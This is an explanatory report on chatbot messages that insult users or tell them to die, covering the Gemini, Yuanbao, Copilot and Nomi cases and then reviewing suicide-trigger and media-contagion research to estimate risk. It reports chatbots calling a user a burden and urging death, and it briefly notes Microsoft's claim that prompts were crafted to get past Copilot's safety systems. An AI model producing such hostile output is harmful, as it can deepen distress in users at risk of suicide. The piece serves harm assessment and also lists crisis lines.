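# How much harm can a single abusive chatbot message do to a vulnerable user?

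## What is an isolated abusive message, and what happened in the known cases?

An isolated abusive message is a hostile or degrading chatbot reply that the user did not ask for and that is not part of a run of similar replies. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and almost all the replies are civil, but on rare occasions a chatbot has told a user that he or she is worthless or ought to die. The harm such a message can do depends heavily on the reader. Most of the concern is for vulnerable users, meaning people who face a raised risk of self-harm or suicide when the message arrives, whether or not the chatbot could have detected that risk.

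Anyone in distress can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland, at any hour. The International Association for Suicide Prevention keeps a list of crisis lines in other countries.

### The Gemini message

The best-known case dates from November 2024. Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework about the problems of ageing adults. Gemini gave ordinary answers until he raised the subject of households without parents. It then returned a short paragraph, unrelated to his question, that addressed him directly, called him a burden on society and asked him to die. Reddy said he had done nothing to incite it, as CBS News reported in *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*. Some Reddit users suspected a hidden manipulation, and Google did not answer questions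 about whether a user could provoke such a reply. But Reddy's sister had posted a working link to the conversation, and Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, described the earlier questions as innocuous.

Reddy told CBS that the message scared him "for more than a day". In a later interview, CBS News' *Michigan college student who was told to "please die" by Google AI*, he described a racing heart, trouble sleeping in the following days and "a sort of post-traumatic stress". No clinician assessed him for the story, but his description is the fullest account anyone has given of how one of these messages affected its reader. His sister, who was sitting beside him when the message appeared, thought it lucky that he had her support. The siblings worried about someone reading the same words while alone, in a bad state and already considering self-harm, because the message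 "could really put them over the edge".

Google replied that language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses", that this response had broken its policies, and that it had acted to prevent similar outputs. It also told Information Age that the incident appeared isolated and specific to one conversation, which it was working to stop people from sharing or continuing. Google did not explain in either statement where the text had come from. "Non-sensical" is also an odd word for the message. It made no sense as an answer to a homework question, but it was coherent as an insult, which is why it frightened him.

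### Other cases, and how far the user steered them

The nearest match is a case from China in early January 2026, when a user asked Yuanbao, a chatbot in the technology company Tencent's messaging app WeChat, for help debugging some code. The chatbot's replies contained insults twice within two hours, including "Get lost", according to The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026). Tencent called this "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output". It also checked its logs and said that the user had done nothing to trigger the reply and that no employee had typed it, as Li (2026) reported in *Tencent apologizes for rude AI*. Tencent had reason to blame the user if it could, so this admission is better evidence of unprovoked abuse than a screenshot. More than one user may have been insulted, since TechNode's *Tencent probes abusive language incident involving Yuanbao AI assistant* (2026) mentions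 screenshots from several users.

Yuanbao insulted a user again in February. A man in Xi'an had asked for a picture with a New Year greeting. After he revised his request several times, Yuanbao replaced the greeting with an obscenity about his mother. Tencent blamed abnormal outputs in multi-turn conversations, according to TechNode's *Tencent apologizes after AI tool Yuanbao uses offensive language toward user* (2026). None of the insults reported in either month referred to death.

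Microsoft's Copilot is a less clear case. *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) described two exchanges from early that year. In one, a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder asked Copilot to leave out emojis because they caused "extreme pain". Copilot kept using them and then wrote that it did not care whether the user lived or died. In the other, Colin Fraser, a data scientist, asked whether he should end his life. The reply first encouraged him to live, then suggested that he might have nothing to live for.

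Microsoft said that users had crafted these prompts to get past its safety systems. Fraser denied any trickery. Gizmodo's review of his full conversation, which Quartz carried, partly supports both accounts. Fraser did seem to be trying to confuse the chatbot at one point, with more than two dozen questions in a single message, but Copilot had misbehaved from its first reply. Fraser, too, had begun by asking it to avoid emojis because, he said, they gave him panic attacks. Such an unusual request in two separate conversations suggests that people were sharing a prompt known to unsettle the system, which supports Microsoft's account. But a person in despair might ask a chatbot in earnest whether to go on living, which weakens the company's defence. Copilot's hostility also ran through many replies, so neither exchange is a clean example of an isolated message.

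Other well-known cases fall further outside the definition. In 2023, shortly after Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, the chatbot sent users long, personal and strange replies under the name "Sydney", and Microsoft temporarily limited the length of conversations in response. In 2025, a chatbot on Nomi, an AI companion service, encouraged its user, Al Nowatzki, to end his life. Futurism's *Alarms Raised*, which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, explains that this happened after months of conversation, during a role-play Nowatzki had written in which the companion character had died and was speaking from the afterlife. He had steered the story close to that output but had not asked for it.

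In the most recent example, from October 2026, a TikTok user provoked an automated job interviewer by answering in gibberish until the avatar called the interview a waste of its time and asked whether he was "having a breakdown". *Footage of AI Job Interviewer Going Berserk Is Genuinely Terrifying* (Tangermann, 2026) is based only on the user's video.

Gemini and Yuanbao are the remaining clear cases of uninvited abuse, and the coverage of them reports distress and annoyance but no self-harm. This is weak evidence that such messages are safe, because each of these cases became public through a user who was well enough, and angry or amused enough, to post it. Someone who read such a message alone during a crisis might never tell anyone. For the same reason, the number of known cases is a very poor measure of how often chatbots produce such text.

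### How a chatbot comes to produce abuse

A language model generates text in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it assigns a probability to each token that could come next, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Developers train their models to make abusive text very unlikely and add filters to catch what still occurs, but a service that sends enough replies can still send some abusive ones. If, for illustration, one reply in a billion were abusive, a service that sends two billion replies a day would send about two abusive ones daily. Once a reply has opened with hostility, more is likely to follow, because the model bases each new token on the text so far, and in human writing one insult often leads to another.

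The topic of a conversation can shift these odds. Niusha Shafiabady, a researcher in computational intelligence, told Information Age that Gemini had built on the theme of the conversation, "which was negative", instead of answering the question. This is plausible, since writing about old age and dependence often mentions burdens. For Yuanbao, an industry analyst cited by Li suggested that the model had picked up bad language from programmers' notes in its training data. Both explanations are outsiders' guesses. "Rare random output" remains the default explanation mostly because nobody has shown a better one.

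A persona can also lead a model to produce this kind of text. Language models can write in almost any character, and whatever sets up the character, whether a company's hidden instructions or a user's story, makes some outputs far more likely. A model playing a ghost who misses her lover will tend to write what such ghosts say in fiction. In Fraser's conversation, Copilot accepted the name Joker for itself, and the Joker is cruel in much of the fiction about him. The user may have set up the persona weeks earlier, without considering where it could lead.

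Hostility in a conversation can also lead to more hostility. Tantucci and Culpeper (2026), in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, tested this with transcripts of five real quarrels over parking spaces, filmed and posted on YouTube. The two linguists gave OpenAI's ChatGPT each quarrel up to a certain point, asked for the "most plausible response" by one of the people in it, then repeated the request at the next turn of the real quarrel. They scored each turn by giving two points for every standard insulting construction, one for every insulting or taboo word, and one for aiming the remark at "you", then adjusting for length. The word "idiot" scores 3 before that adjustment.

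ChatGPT was less rude than the humans overall, whose turns scored about half a point higher (0.53, with a 95% credible interval of 0.04 to 0.73). Sarcasm and other implied rudeness, however, appeared in 27% of ChatGPT's turns and 9% of the humans'. ChatGPT's score also rose by roughly one point every fifteen turns as the quarrels went on, and it eventually wrote swear words and a threat to damage a car. The manuscript gives this slope as 0.08 with an interval of 0.1 to 0.14, presumably a misprint because the interval excludes the estimate. The authors also conclude that ChatGPT matched the rudeness of the previous turn, but their evidence is weak because it comes from five quarrels and the estimated effect is near zero with a wide interval (−0.44 to 0.65).

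The larger limitation is that ChatGPT was writing lines for a character in someone else's argument, not exchanging insults with a user. At certain points it asked for confirmation that the work was academic. Lancaster University claimed in its press release, *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge", which the experiment could not have detected. OpenAI replied that the researchers had tested GPT-4o, a model it no longer offers, and that it had since improved reliability in long conversations, as Desmarais (2026) reported in *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds*. The exact figures therefore describe a retired product, but language models generally continue in the tone of the text they receive. This could make a hostile reply more likely for a user who is angry or full of self-loathing, but it cannot account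 for the Gemini or Yuanbao cases, where the reports describe no hostility to mirror.

### Suicidal states and the arithmetic of risk

Discussions of chatbot harm often fail to distinguish between suicidal thoughts, plans, attempts and deaths, as researchers do. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan or any intent to act. A person has a plan once they have worked out how or when to do it. An attempt is an act of self-injury, done with at least some intent to die, that the person survives. If the person dies, the act is a suicide. Self-harm is a broader term for any deliberate self-injury, whatever the intent. People do not go through these states in a fixed order, and some attempt suicide without a plan. Most people who think about suicide never attempt it, and most who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. A finding that an experience increases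 suicidal thoughts therefore does not show that it increases deaths, let alone by the same proportion.

Risk needs similar care. The baseline risk is the chance of a suicidal act in a given period had the message never arrived. The relative risk is the risk after the message divided by that baseline. The absolute added risk is the risk after the message minus the baseline, so that

absolute added risk = baseline risk × (relative risk − 1).

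Suppose, using invented figures, that one reader has a baseline risk of one in a million over the next day, and another, who is in an acute crisis, has a baseline of one in a thousand. If a message doubles the risk for both, the relative risk is 2 in each case, but the added risk is one in a million for the first reader and one in a thousand for the second. The expected harm is therefore a thousand times greater for the reader in crisis. If people in crisis are also more sensitive to such messages, the difference is even larger.

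### Offensiveness, likelihood and severity

How offensive a message is, how likely it is to injure its reader and how bad the injury could be are separate questions, but people reacting to these incidents tend to consider only the first. Yuanbao's obscenity about a man's mother was grossly offensive but, from what is known about him, very unlikely to injure him. Copilot's suggestion that Fraser might have nothing to live for contained no swear words or standard insults and would score low on a scale like Tantucci and Culpeper's. But it could be far more dangerous than Yuanbao's message if sent to someone who had asked the same question sincerely.

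The OECD's *Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction* (2026), an AI-written entry in a monitor of AI incidents, counts the episode as an incident because the insults "directly caused harm to the user by offensive language". This treats the insult itself as harm, whether or not it did the user any further damage. Harms also differ in severity and likelihood. The most likely injury from a message like Gemini's is a few bad days of the sort Reddy described, while the worst possible outcome is death. A small chance of death can outweigh a large chance of a few bad days, particularly for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

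The Reddy siblings think one message can push a person in crisis to attempt suicide. Somebody already close to acting may need very little more, and a direct request to die from a system they trust for everyday help could be enough. Others think isolated insults matter little compared with long harmful conversations. A stray output is over in seconds and easy to dismiss as a malfunction, whereas the lawsuits over users' deaths mostly concern weeks or months of exchanges. Both views could be right, because the siblings are describing relative risk for a few people at their worst moment, while their opponents are describing where most of the total harm lies. They disagree about whether a single remark can measurably raise the risk of a suicidal act even in someone already close to it.

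## Can one event tip a vulnerable person into a suicidal act?

Researchers cannot ethically insult suicidal people in an experiment, so the evidence is indirect. Instead, they ask people at risk about their thoughts several times a day, interview survivors soon after an attempt, or compare the day of an attempt with another day in the same person's life. The results suggest that a single event, particularly a quarrel or a rejection, can raise the risk for some hours in an already vulnerable person. But most of the events in these studies were much more serious than a hostile chatbot message.

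### How suicidal thoughts rise and fall

Most older studies questioned people months or years apart and so missed any change in between. Smartphones made it possible to track such changes through ecological momentary assessment, in which an app prompts people several times a day to rate how they feel at that moment. In *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors*, Kleiman, Turner and colleagues (2017) used this method with 54 adults who had attempted suicide in the past year and with 36 psychiatric inpatients. In both groups, more than a quarter of the ratings of suicidal ideation differed from the rating a few hours earlier by at least one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread. Nearly every participant had at least one change of that size.

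People also differ from one another in lasting ways. *Do Feelings of Defeat and Entrapment Change over Time?* cites an earlier study in which changes within the same person over time accounted for 25% of the variation in passive suicidal ideation, such as wishing not to wake up, and 36% of the variation in active suicidal ideation. The rest came from differences between people.

*Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking* (Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) examined how long the peaks last in 105 adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week. Over six weeks, the participants completed 20,255 short surveys, some ten minutes apart, rating their desire to kill themselves and their intent to do so "right now" from 0 to 10. Elevated states lasted one to three hours on average. Intent passed more quickly than desire. A person's current intent helped predict later intent for only two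 or three hours, while desire helped predict later desire for about 20. The estimates depended heavily on how far apart the surveys were, and severe desire seemed to last 9.5 hours when measured by the widely spaced surveys alone but 1.4 hours when measured by the closely spaced ones.

High intent was uncommon even in this group. Ratings of 8 or more made up 6% of the total and came from 31 of the 105 participants, and for about three quarters of them the most common answer to the intent question was zero. A chatbot message that arrives at a random moment will therefore usually reach the reader when intent is not high, even if they have had suicidal thoughts that week. It is harder to say what happens when a message arrives while intent is high, because the team measured thoughts, not acts.

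### From decision to act

Interviews with survivors suggest that people can go from deciding on suicide to attempting it within minutes. Means Matter's *When?*, a page from a suicide-prevention project at Harvard, cites a 2001 study of people who had nearly died in an attempt. In that study, 24% said less than five minutes had passed between the decision and the attempt, and another 47% said an hour or less. Researchers at an Austrian psychiatric hospital asked 82 patients, within three days of an attempt, about the time since their first current thought of suicide instead, and 39 said it was ten minutes or less.

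Such answers are easy to over-interpret. Coppersmith's participants had had suicidal thoughts on a median of 1,825 days, or five years' worth. Someone with that history can truthfully report that the latest thought began ten minutes before an attempt, even though they had been suicidal many times before. Survivors may also misremember, because they are trying to time a few minutes of extreme distress, perhaps after drinking, and some may find a sudden impulse easier to admit to than a plan. The answers also exclude people who died, who may have planned for longer.

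*Interpersonal and targeted rejection life stressors* (Scott, Malcolm and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found a longer window, in which most people who went from suicidal thoughts to suicidal behaviour did so within 12 hours. One event can matter in a window of minutes to half a day. A person who gets through those hours has often got through the most dangerous part.

### Comparing a person with themselves

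The simplest way to look for triggers is to ask what happened beforehand. In *Identifying Distinguishable Clinical Profiles Between Single Suicide Attempters and Re-Attempters*, 61% of patients named interpersonal conflict as a motive or trigger for their latest attempt. Means Matter cites official investigations in which a third of young people who died by suicide had faced a crisis within the previous 24 hours. Neither figure measures how often the same people had quarrels or crises on days when they did not attempt suicide.

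Comparing people who attempted suicide with similar people who did not helps answer this question, but only partly. For *Negative Life Events and Attempted Suicide in Rural China*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2015) interviewed 409 people whom hospitals had treated after an attempt and 409 villagers of the same sex and similar age. Half of the first group reported a bad event in the month before the attempt, against 7% of the villagers in the month before their interview. After adjustment for other differences, the odds ratio was 21.7. (The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. An odds ratio divides the odds with an exposure by the odds without it. For rare outcomes such as suicide attempts, it is close to the relative risk.) For quarrels with a spouse over the past year, the adjusted odds ratio was 178, with a 95% confidence interval from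 30 to 1,066.

The 178-fold increase in risk overstates the effect of a quarrel. Half of the interviews took place five months or more after the attempt, and a person who has spent months trying to explain an attempt will remember a quarrel before it better than a neighbour with nothing to explain. The groups also differed in many other ways. About a third of those who had attempted suicide had a mental disorder, compared with one in twenty of the villagers, and statistical adjustment can only account for the differences that researchers measure.

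The case-crossover design avoids the second problem by using each person as his or her own control. Researchers compare the hours before an attempt with a matching period in the same person's life, such as the same hours a day earlier. Genes, childhood and long-standing illness are the same in both periods, so they cannot explain why an event turns up more often in one of them. With one comparison period per person, the calculation is simple:

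odds ratio = people exposed only before the attempt ÷ people exposed only in the comparison period.

In an invented example, 40 people quarrelled only in the six hours before the attempt, and 10 quarrelled only in the same hours of the previous day. The odds ratio is 40 divided by 10, or 4. People who quarrelled in both periods, or in neither, do not affect it.

MSRC's *A controlled examination of acute warning signs for suicide attempts*, a summary from an American military research consortium, describes a study of this kind with 349 adults in hospital after a suicide attempt. Nine signs distinguished the six hours before the attempt from the same hours a day earlier. One was a negative interpersonal event, such as a breakup or a conflict. Others were drinking alcohol, feeling like a burden and seeing no reason to live. Events at work, with money or with the law were not among the nine,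 perhaps because few people had one in so short a time. The largest odds ratio, about 36 with a very wide interval, was for putting one's affairs in order, which is a preparation for an attempt rather than a trigger. It was roughly ten times as large as the others, which suggests an odds ratio of around 3 or 4 for a negative interpersonal event.

Alcohol appears to be at least as strong a trigger. Bagge, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Alcohol as an acute risk factor for recent suicide attempts*, studied 192 people who had recently attempted suicide and reported an odds ratio of 6.3 for alcohol use, after adjusting for drug use and negative events. In Tehran, Ghanbari, Malakouti and colleagues (2015), in *Alcohol Abuse and Suicide Attempt in Iran*, found odds ratios between 22 and 27 for heavy drinking in the six hours before an attempt, again with wide confidence intervals.

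Scott and colleagues asked which kinds of conflict matter most. They interviewed 143 young adults every four months, collecting 64,731 days of data. All participants were receiving mental health care and had recently had suicidal thoughts or shown suicidal behaviour. Raters who did not know participants' symptoms scored how stressful each event would be for a typical person. The raters also identified cases of "targeted rejection", in which someone deliberately rejects the participant, only the participant is affected, and the participant loses a relationship or social status. Standard examples are being left by a partner and being fired.

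More severe targeted rejection was associated with more suicidal behaviour on the same day and the next. No other kind of stressor predicted next-day behaviour, and none of them predicted next-day ideation. The paper describes the effect as a 60% increase, but by its own formula the plotted value of 0.60 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.5. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the effect is per point of severity or per standard deviation. If it is per point, as the labels on the estimates suggest, an event rated 3 out of 5 for severity would have an odds ratio of about 3.4 (1.5 cubed), close to the estimate from the hospital study.

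That agreement is encouraging, but the evidence is limited to 99 targeted rejections and 104 reports of suicidal behaviour, which included preparations as well as attempts. A chatbot's insult would also fit the definition of targeted rejection poorly. It is aimed only at the user, but the user usually loses no relationship or standing, and it is doubtful that software can intend to reject anyone.

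### A trigger fixed by the calendar

Both studies relied on memory and left the direction of cause uncertain, since a person who is becoming suicidal may start more quarrels. A date avoids these problems because it is recorded in official registers and doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. *Suicide Around the Anniversary of a Parent's Death in Sweden* (Grotta, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined 7,694 people who had lost a parent as adults and later died by suicide. It compared the day of each suicide with the same weekdays in the same month, so a suicide on a Monday in March was compared with the other Mondays of that March.

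Among women, the odds ratio for the period from the anniversary to two days afterwards was 1.67 (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.62). Among men, the odds were lower on the anniversary and the day before it, with a ratio of 0.57 (0.36 to 0.92). Grotta and colleagues speculate that men may get more support from people around them at that time. Chance is another possible explanation, since the team tested 29 overlapping periods for each sex and the numbers were small. Eight women died on an anniversary, compared with about six expected if deaths were spread evenly over the year. If the estimate for women is right, the three-day period accounts for roughly a dozen extra deaths among 2,255.

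The anniversary of a parent's death is still one of the more useful comparisons for a chatbot message, because it also changes nothing in a person's circumstances. The parent died years ago, and the date is only a reminder. If the result for women holds, a reminder alone can raise the risk of suicide for a few days. But the effect is modest, and the grief behind the anniversary is real and personal, unlike a stray chatbot output.

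### Being called a burden

The psychologist Thomas Joiner's interpersonal theory of suicide gives a reason to worry about messages that tell a person they are a burden or don't belong. *Interpersonal theory of suicide* (Forkmann, Glaesmer and colleagues, 2020) describes the theory's three parts. The first two are perceived burdensomeness, the belief that one's existence is a burden on family, friends or society, and thwarted belongingness, the feeling of being cut off from others and part of no valued group. According to the theory, either can produce a passive wish to die, and the two together, when they seem permanent, produce an active desire for suicide. A person acts on that desire only if they also have the third part, the capability for suicide, which means little fear of death and a high tolerance for pain. People acquire much of this capability through painful and frightening experiences,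 including earlier self-harm.

The first of these beliefs appears almost word for word in Gemini's message to Vidhay Reddy, which called him a burden on society. A reader who already holds the belief could take such a message as outside confirmation. It would affect other readers less, and a few sentences are unlikely to change anyone's fear of death or tolerance for pain. If the theory is right, the message could strengthen the wish to die in some readers, but it could lead to an act only in those who already had the capability.

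Forkmann and colleagues tested the theory on 308 inpatients in Germany admitted after a suicide attempt or with severe suicidal thoughts. Of the 175 with complete information over the following year, 43 attempted suicide. The combination of all three factors did not predict these attempts, which counts against the theory's central claim, although 43 is a small number for testing a three-way interaction. Burdensomeness alone did predict attempts, and each standard deviation increase multiplied the odds by 2.34 (interval 1.59 to 3.58).

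Other results support this. Feeling like a burden was one of the nine signs in the hospital study, but a lack of belonging no longer counted as a sign once the researchers accounted for the other thoughts. About a quarter of the patients in *Identifying Distinguishable Clinical Profiles* named feeling like a burden and feeling disconnected as central motives.

The evidence is weaker on whether a momentary rise in burdensomeness brings on suicidal thoughts. Joiner regarded the feeling as fairly stable, but Kleiman and colleagues saw it change considerably within hours. It rose and fell with suicidal ideation but did little to predict how ideation would change by the next assessment. *Do Feelings of Defeat and Entrapment Change over Time?* cites two studies in which burdensomeness did predict later ideation. All of this research concerns what people believe about themselves, and none of these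 researchers measured what happens when another person or a machine tells them they are a burden.

### Why a trigger is not a sufficient cause

Most triggers are not followed by a suicidal act, even among people at high risk. Scott's participants went through 1,197 interpersonal events of at least some severity but reported suicidal behaviour on only 104 occasions, and 98 of the 143 reported none. Many attempts also have no obvious trigger. The review *Adjustment Disorder and Suicidal Behaviours Presenting in the General Medical Setting* cites a 1998 study of 308 people in a Bangalore hospital, 58% of whom had no identifiable trigger for their attempt.

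An event raises the risk in combination with other factors, such as depression, alcohol, earlier attempts, isolation or lack of sleep. It therefore makes little sense to call the last event before a death the cause, or to dismiss that event because the person was already ill. If an act needed both the illness and the event, it would not have happened at that time had either been absent.

A case-crossover study explains why an attempt happened on one day and not on another, but it cannot show whether the person would otherwise have made an attempt a week later. Triggers might mostly change the timing of attempts that would have happened anyway. The short peaks in Coppersmith's data are evidence against this, since a person who gets through two or three hours of high intent may not return to that state for a long time, if ever. But nobody has followed enough people closely enough to say how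 many attempts triggers add and how many they only bring forward.

No one can reliably predict which people an event will tip into a suicide attempt. The main meta-analysis of risk factors, by Franklin and colleagues in 2017, pooled 365 longitudinal studies. According to Forkmann and colleagues' summary, it found that the known factors were weak and inaccurate predictors of suicidal behaviour, and that prediction had not improved in 50 years. Melzer, Forkmann and Teismann (2024), in *Suicide Crisis Syndrome*, call the accuracy of prediction "alarmingly poor". This is partly because researchers studied periods that were too long. Kleiman and colleagues note that less than 1% of the research on risk factors covered periods of a week or less.

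Suicidal acts are so rare that even a much better test would mostly flag people who would not attempt suicide. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people in a population of a million will attempt suicide in the coming week, and that a test identifies 80 of them while wrongly flagging 10% of everyone else. It would flag about 100,000 people, fewer than one in a thousand of whom would make an attempt, and it would miss the other 20 who did. Burdensomeness, the best predictor of the three factors in Forkmann's study, is much less accurate than this invented test. A randomly chosen patient who went on to attempt suicide had a higher burdensomeness score than a randomly chosen patient who did not about 73% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

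Triggers can be harmful even if nobody can predict whom they will affect, just as icy roads cause crashes although nobody can say which driver will skid. Because prediction is poor, a chatbot company cannot assume it knows which of its users are safe to insult.

### How many users are vulnerable

The best-known estimate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The company estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI had recently reported about 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can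 change the figures considerably.

The estimate is based on what people type, and many people in crisis don't mention it. It leaves out a student in crisis who asks only for help with an essay, and someone who wishes to be dead but mentions no plan or intent. Automated detection may also wrongly count some novelists, worried relatives and people testing the system. The weekly figure doesn't show how many different people would be counted over a year, because some return every week and others appear once.

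The number of users close to acting at any given minute is probably far below 1.2 million. All of Coppersmith's participants had had suicidal thoughts in the week before they joined the study, but most never reported high intent during it, and for those who did, it usually passed within hours. Some users who are close to acting will not have told the chatbot that they are suicidal, though, and an abusive output that arises at random is as likely to reach them as anyone else.

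## What do suicide contagion and safe-messaging research say about one exposure?

A news story about a stranger's suicide resembles a chatbot message more than a quarrel or a loss does, because it reaches people only as words and pictures and changes nothing in their circumstances. Millions of people see such stories at about the same time, so an effect can show up in national death counts. Heavy coverage of a celebrity's suicide probably leads to more suicides, but the added risk seems to be between a few and a few dozen in a million per person reached. An abusive message lacks most of the features that seem to make such coverage dangerous, but it tells the reader personally to die, which news stories never do.

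### Suicides after news coverage

The Werther effect is a rise in suicides after prominent coverage or portrayal of a suicide. It is named after Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose hero takes his own life. Some of its readers reportedly did the same.

The main evidence is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, found 31 studies that compared the number of suicides before and after news coverage. In the 14 better-quality studies of celebrity suicides, suicides in the general population rose by 13% afterward (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%), typically over 28 days. Summaries such as *Position paper on symbiotic intelligence in healthcare* (2026) wrongly attribute this figure to all 31 studies. When the coverage reported the method,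 suicides by that method rose by 30% (18% to 44%). Coverage of suicide in general had no clear effect. In five studies, each additional article multiplied the suicide rate by 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008), which is close to no change.

Most of these studies use a before-and-after design called an interrupted time series. Researchers fit a statistical model to the number of suicides before the celebrity's death, allowing for seasons and long-term trends, and use it to forecast how many suicides would have happened anyway. The estimated effect is the actual count minus the forecast. *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams* (Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes, 2018) applied this design to the actor's death in August 2014. The model forecast 16,849 suicides in the United States from August to December, but there were 18,690, an excess of 1,841. The paper reports a 9.85% increase,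 which is the excess divided by the actual count. Divided by the forecast, the increase is 10.9%.

This design cannot show whether the people who died had seen any of the coverage. Something else at the same time might also explain a rise, although the timing makes that less likely. In *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, a study from South Korea, suicides did not change noticeably in the ten days before a celebrity's suicide. They began to rise the day after and peaked on the fourth day, at about 29% above normal.

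The 13% figure is probably somewhat too high. Studies with weak or null results seem to be missing from the published literature, and three of the 14 studies concerned Williams alone. When Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues kept only one of those three, the estimate fell to 10%. A separate check that added the weaker studies also gave 10%. The results also differed between studies by much more than chance would explain. Suicides rose by 17% in studies of entertainers but by 8% in studies of other celebrities, some of them regional politicians most people would not have known.

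Reviewers disagree about how firm the link is between media stories about suicide and later suicides. Domaradzki (2021) reviewed 108 papers in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* and concluded that most of the research supports a causal relationship. But an older review of 55 studies, which Niederkrotenthaler's team cites, found an apparent effect only 36% of the time. Both conclusions could be right if stories about the suicides of famous entertainers have a real effect and most other stories have little or none.

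Even a famous entertainer's death may have no clear effect on suicides in some countries. *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales* (Pitman, Fink and Whitley, 2021) reports 2,051 suicides in the months after Robin Williams's death, compared with 1,949 expected. That 5% difference could easily be chance, so there may have been no effect, or one too small for the study to detect. Similar studies in the United States, Canada and Australia had found rises of about 10%. Williams may have mattered less to British audiences, since one of his best-known films took $0.55 per head in the United Kingdom and $0.84 in North America. More restrained coverage is another possible explanation, but other journalists strongly criticised the British coverage at the time, and nobody has compared it systematically with coverage elsewhere.

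### Suicides after fiction

The evidence on fictional suicides is thinner. Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide*, found 12 usable studies, six of suicides and six of suicide attempts. Only two of the studies of suicides were of reasonable quality, and both concerned the first season of *13 Reasons Why*, a 2017 Netflix series about a teenager's suicide. Together they showed an 18% rise in suicides (interval 9% to 27%) among young people, the show's target audience. The two better studies of attempts gave an estimated rise of 33%, but the interval ran from a 16% fall to a 109% rise. The 18% figure therefore applies to only one series and is probably too high, because here too studies that found no effect seem to be missing.

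Critics of that series said that it showed a suicide method, presented seeking help as futile and suggested that a suicide could benefit other people. Gemini's message to Vidhay Reddy came close to the last of these by implying that others would be better off without him. The studies cannot show which part of the series did the damage, if any single part did.

### From a population figure to a risk per person

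A percentage rise in a country's suicides shows little about the risk to any one reader. To estimate that risk, divide the extra deaths by the number of people reached:

extra deaths per person reached = expected deaths × (rate ratio − 1) ÷ people reached.

The rate ratio is the relative risk for a whole population, so a 13% rise is a ratio of 1.13. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports 48,824 US suicides in 2024 and a provisional 48,789 in 2025, or about 4,070 a month. A 13% rise for one month would mean about 529 extra deaths. If the coverage reached 100 million people, that would be about 5.3 extra deaths per million people reached, or one in 190,000.

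The figure of 100 million is an assumption, but a survey did measure how closely Americans followed the news of Williams's death. In Pew Research Center's *August 14-17, 2014 Omnibus* (2014), 27% of 1,000 American adults said they had followed it very closely, 35% fairly closely and 23% not too closely. The country had roughly 235 million adults, judging by a government survey from that year in which 9.4 million adults were 4% of the total. About 63 million people therefore followed the story very closely, 146 million at least fairly closely and 200 million to some extent. The table combines these figures with the monthly counts from Fink and colleagues.

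| Extra deaths | Number of people reached | Extra deaths per million reached |
|---|---|---|
| 326 (8% rise for one month at the 2024 level) | 100 million (assumed) | 3.3 |
| 529 (13% rise) | 100 million (assumed) | 5.3 |
| 732 (18% rise) | 100 million (assumed) | 7.3 |
| 1,003 (August and September 2014) | 146 million (followed at least fairly closely) | 6.9 |
| 1,841 (August to December 2014) | 200 million (followed to some extent) | 9.2 |
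| 1,841 (August to December 2014) | 146 million (followed at least fairly closely) | 12.6 |
| 1,841 (August to December 2014) | 63 million (followed very closely) | 29 |

The estimates vary about ninefold, from one in 300,000 to one in 34,000, depending mostly on who counts as reached and how many months of extra deaths are attributed to the coverage. The last row assumes that every extra death was among people who followed the story very closely, which is unlikely. If other countries respond as England and Wales did, the true figure for many celebrity deaths could be close to zero.

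The 13% rise is a national figure that includes people who never saw the coverage, so the rise among those who did must be larger. The American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026) gives a rate of 14.4 suicides per 100,000 people a year, or 12 per million a month. If the extra deaths all occurred among the 100 million people reached, at 5.3 per million, their risk for that month rose by about 44%.

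The added risk is also unlikely to be spread evenly. In the government survey, 9.4 million adults, or 4%, had seriously considered suicide in the past year. If all the extra deaths came from this group, and its members were as likely as anyone else to see the coverage, their added risk would be 25 times the average. For the second row of the table, that is about 130 per million, or one in 7,500. Assuming that all the extra deaths came from this group is extreme, but its added risk is probably above average. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite studies of individuals in which suicide stories worsened mood, self-esteem and suicidal thoughts, especially in people who had contemplated suicide before.

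None of these figures is for a single exposure. Someone who followed the story closely in August 2014 probably saw dozens of reports, posts and tributes, and coverage continued until December. The estimate for each additional article is closer to one exposure. With 133 suicides a day in the United States, a ratio of 1.002 would mean about a quarter of an extra death nationwide per article, with an interval from 0.4 fewer deaths to 1.1 more. Even the upper end would usually be a very small risk when divided among an article's readers. But four of the five studies behind that ratio came from Taiwan and Hong Kong, and they mixed harmful stories with helpful ones, so opposite effects may offset each other in the average.

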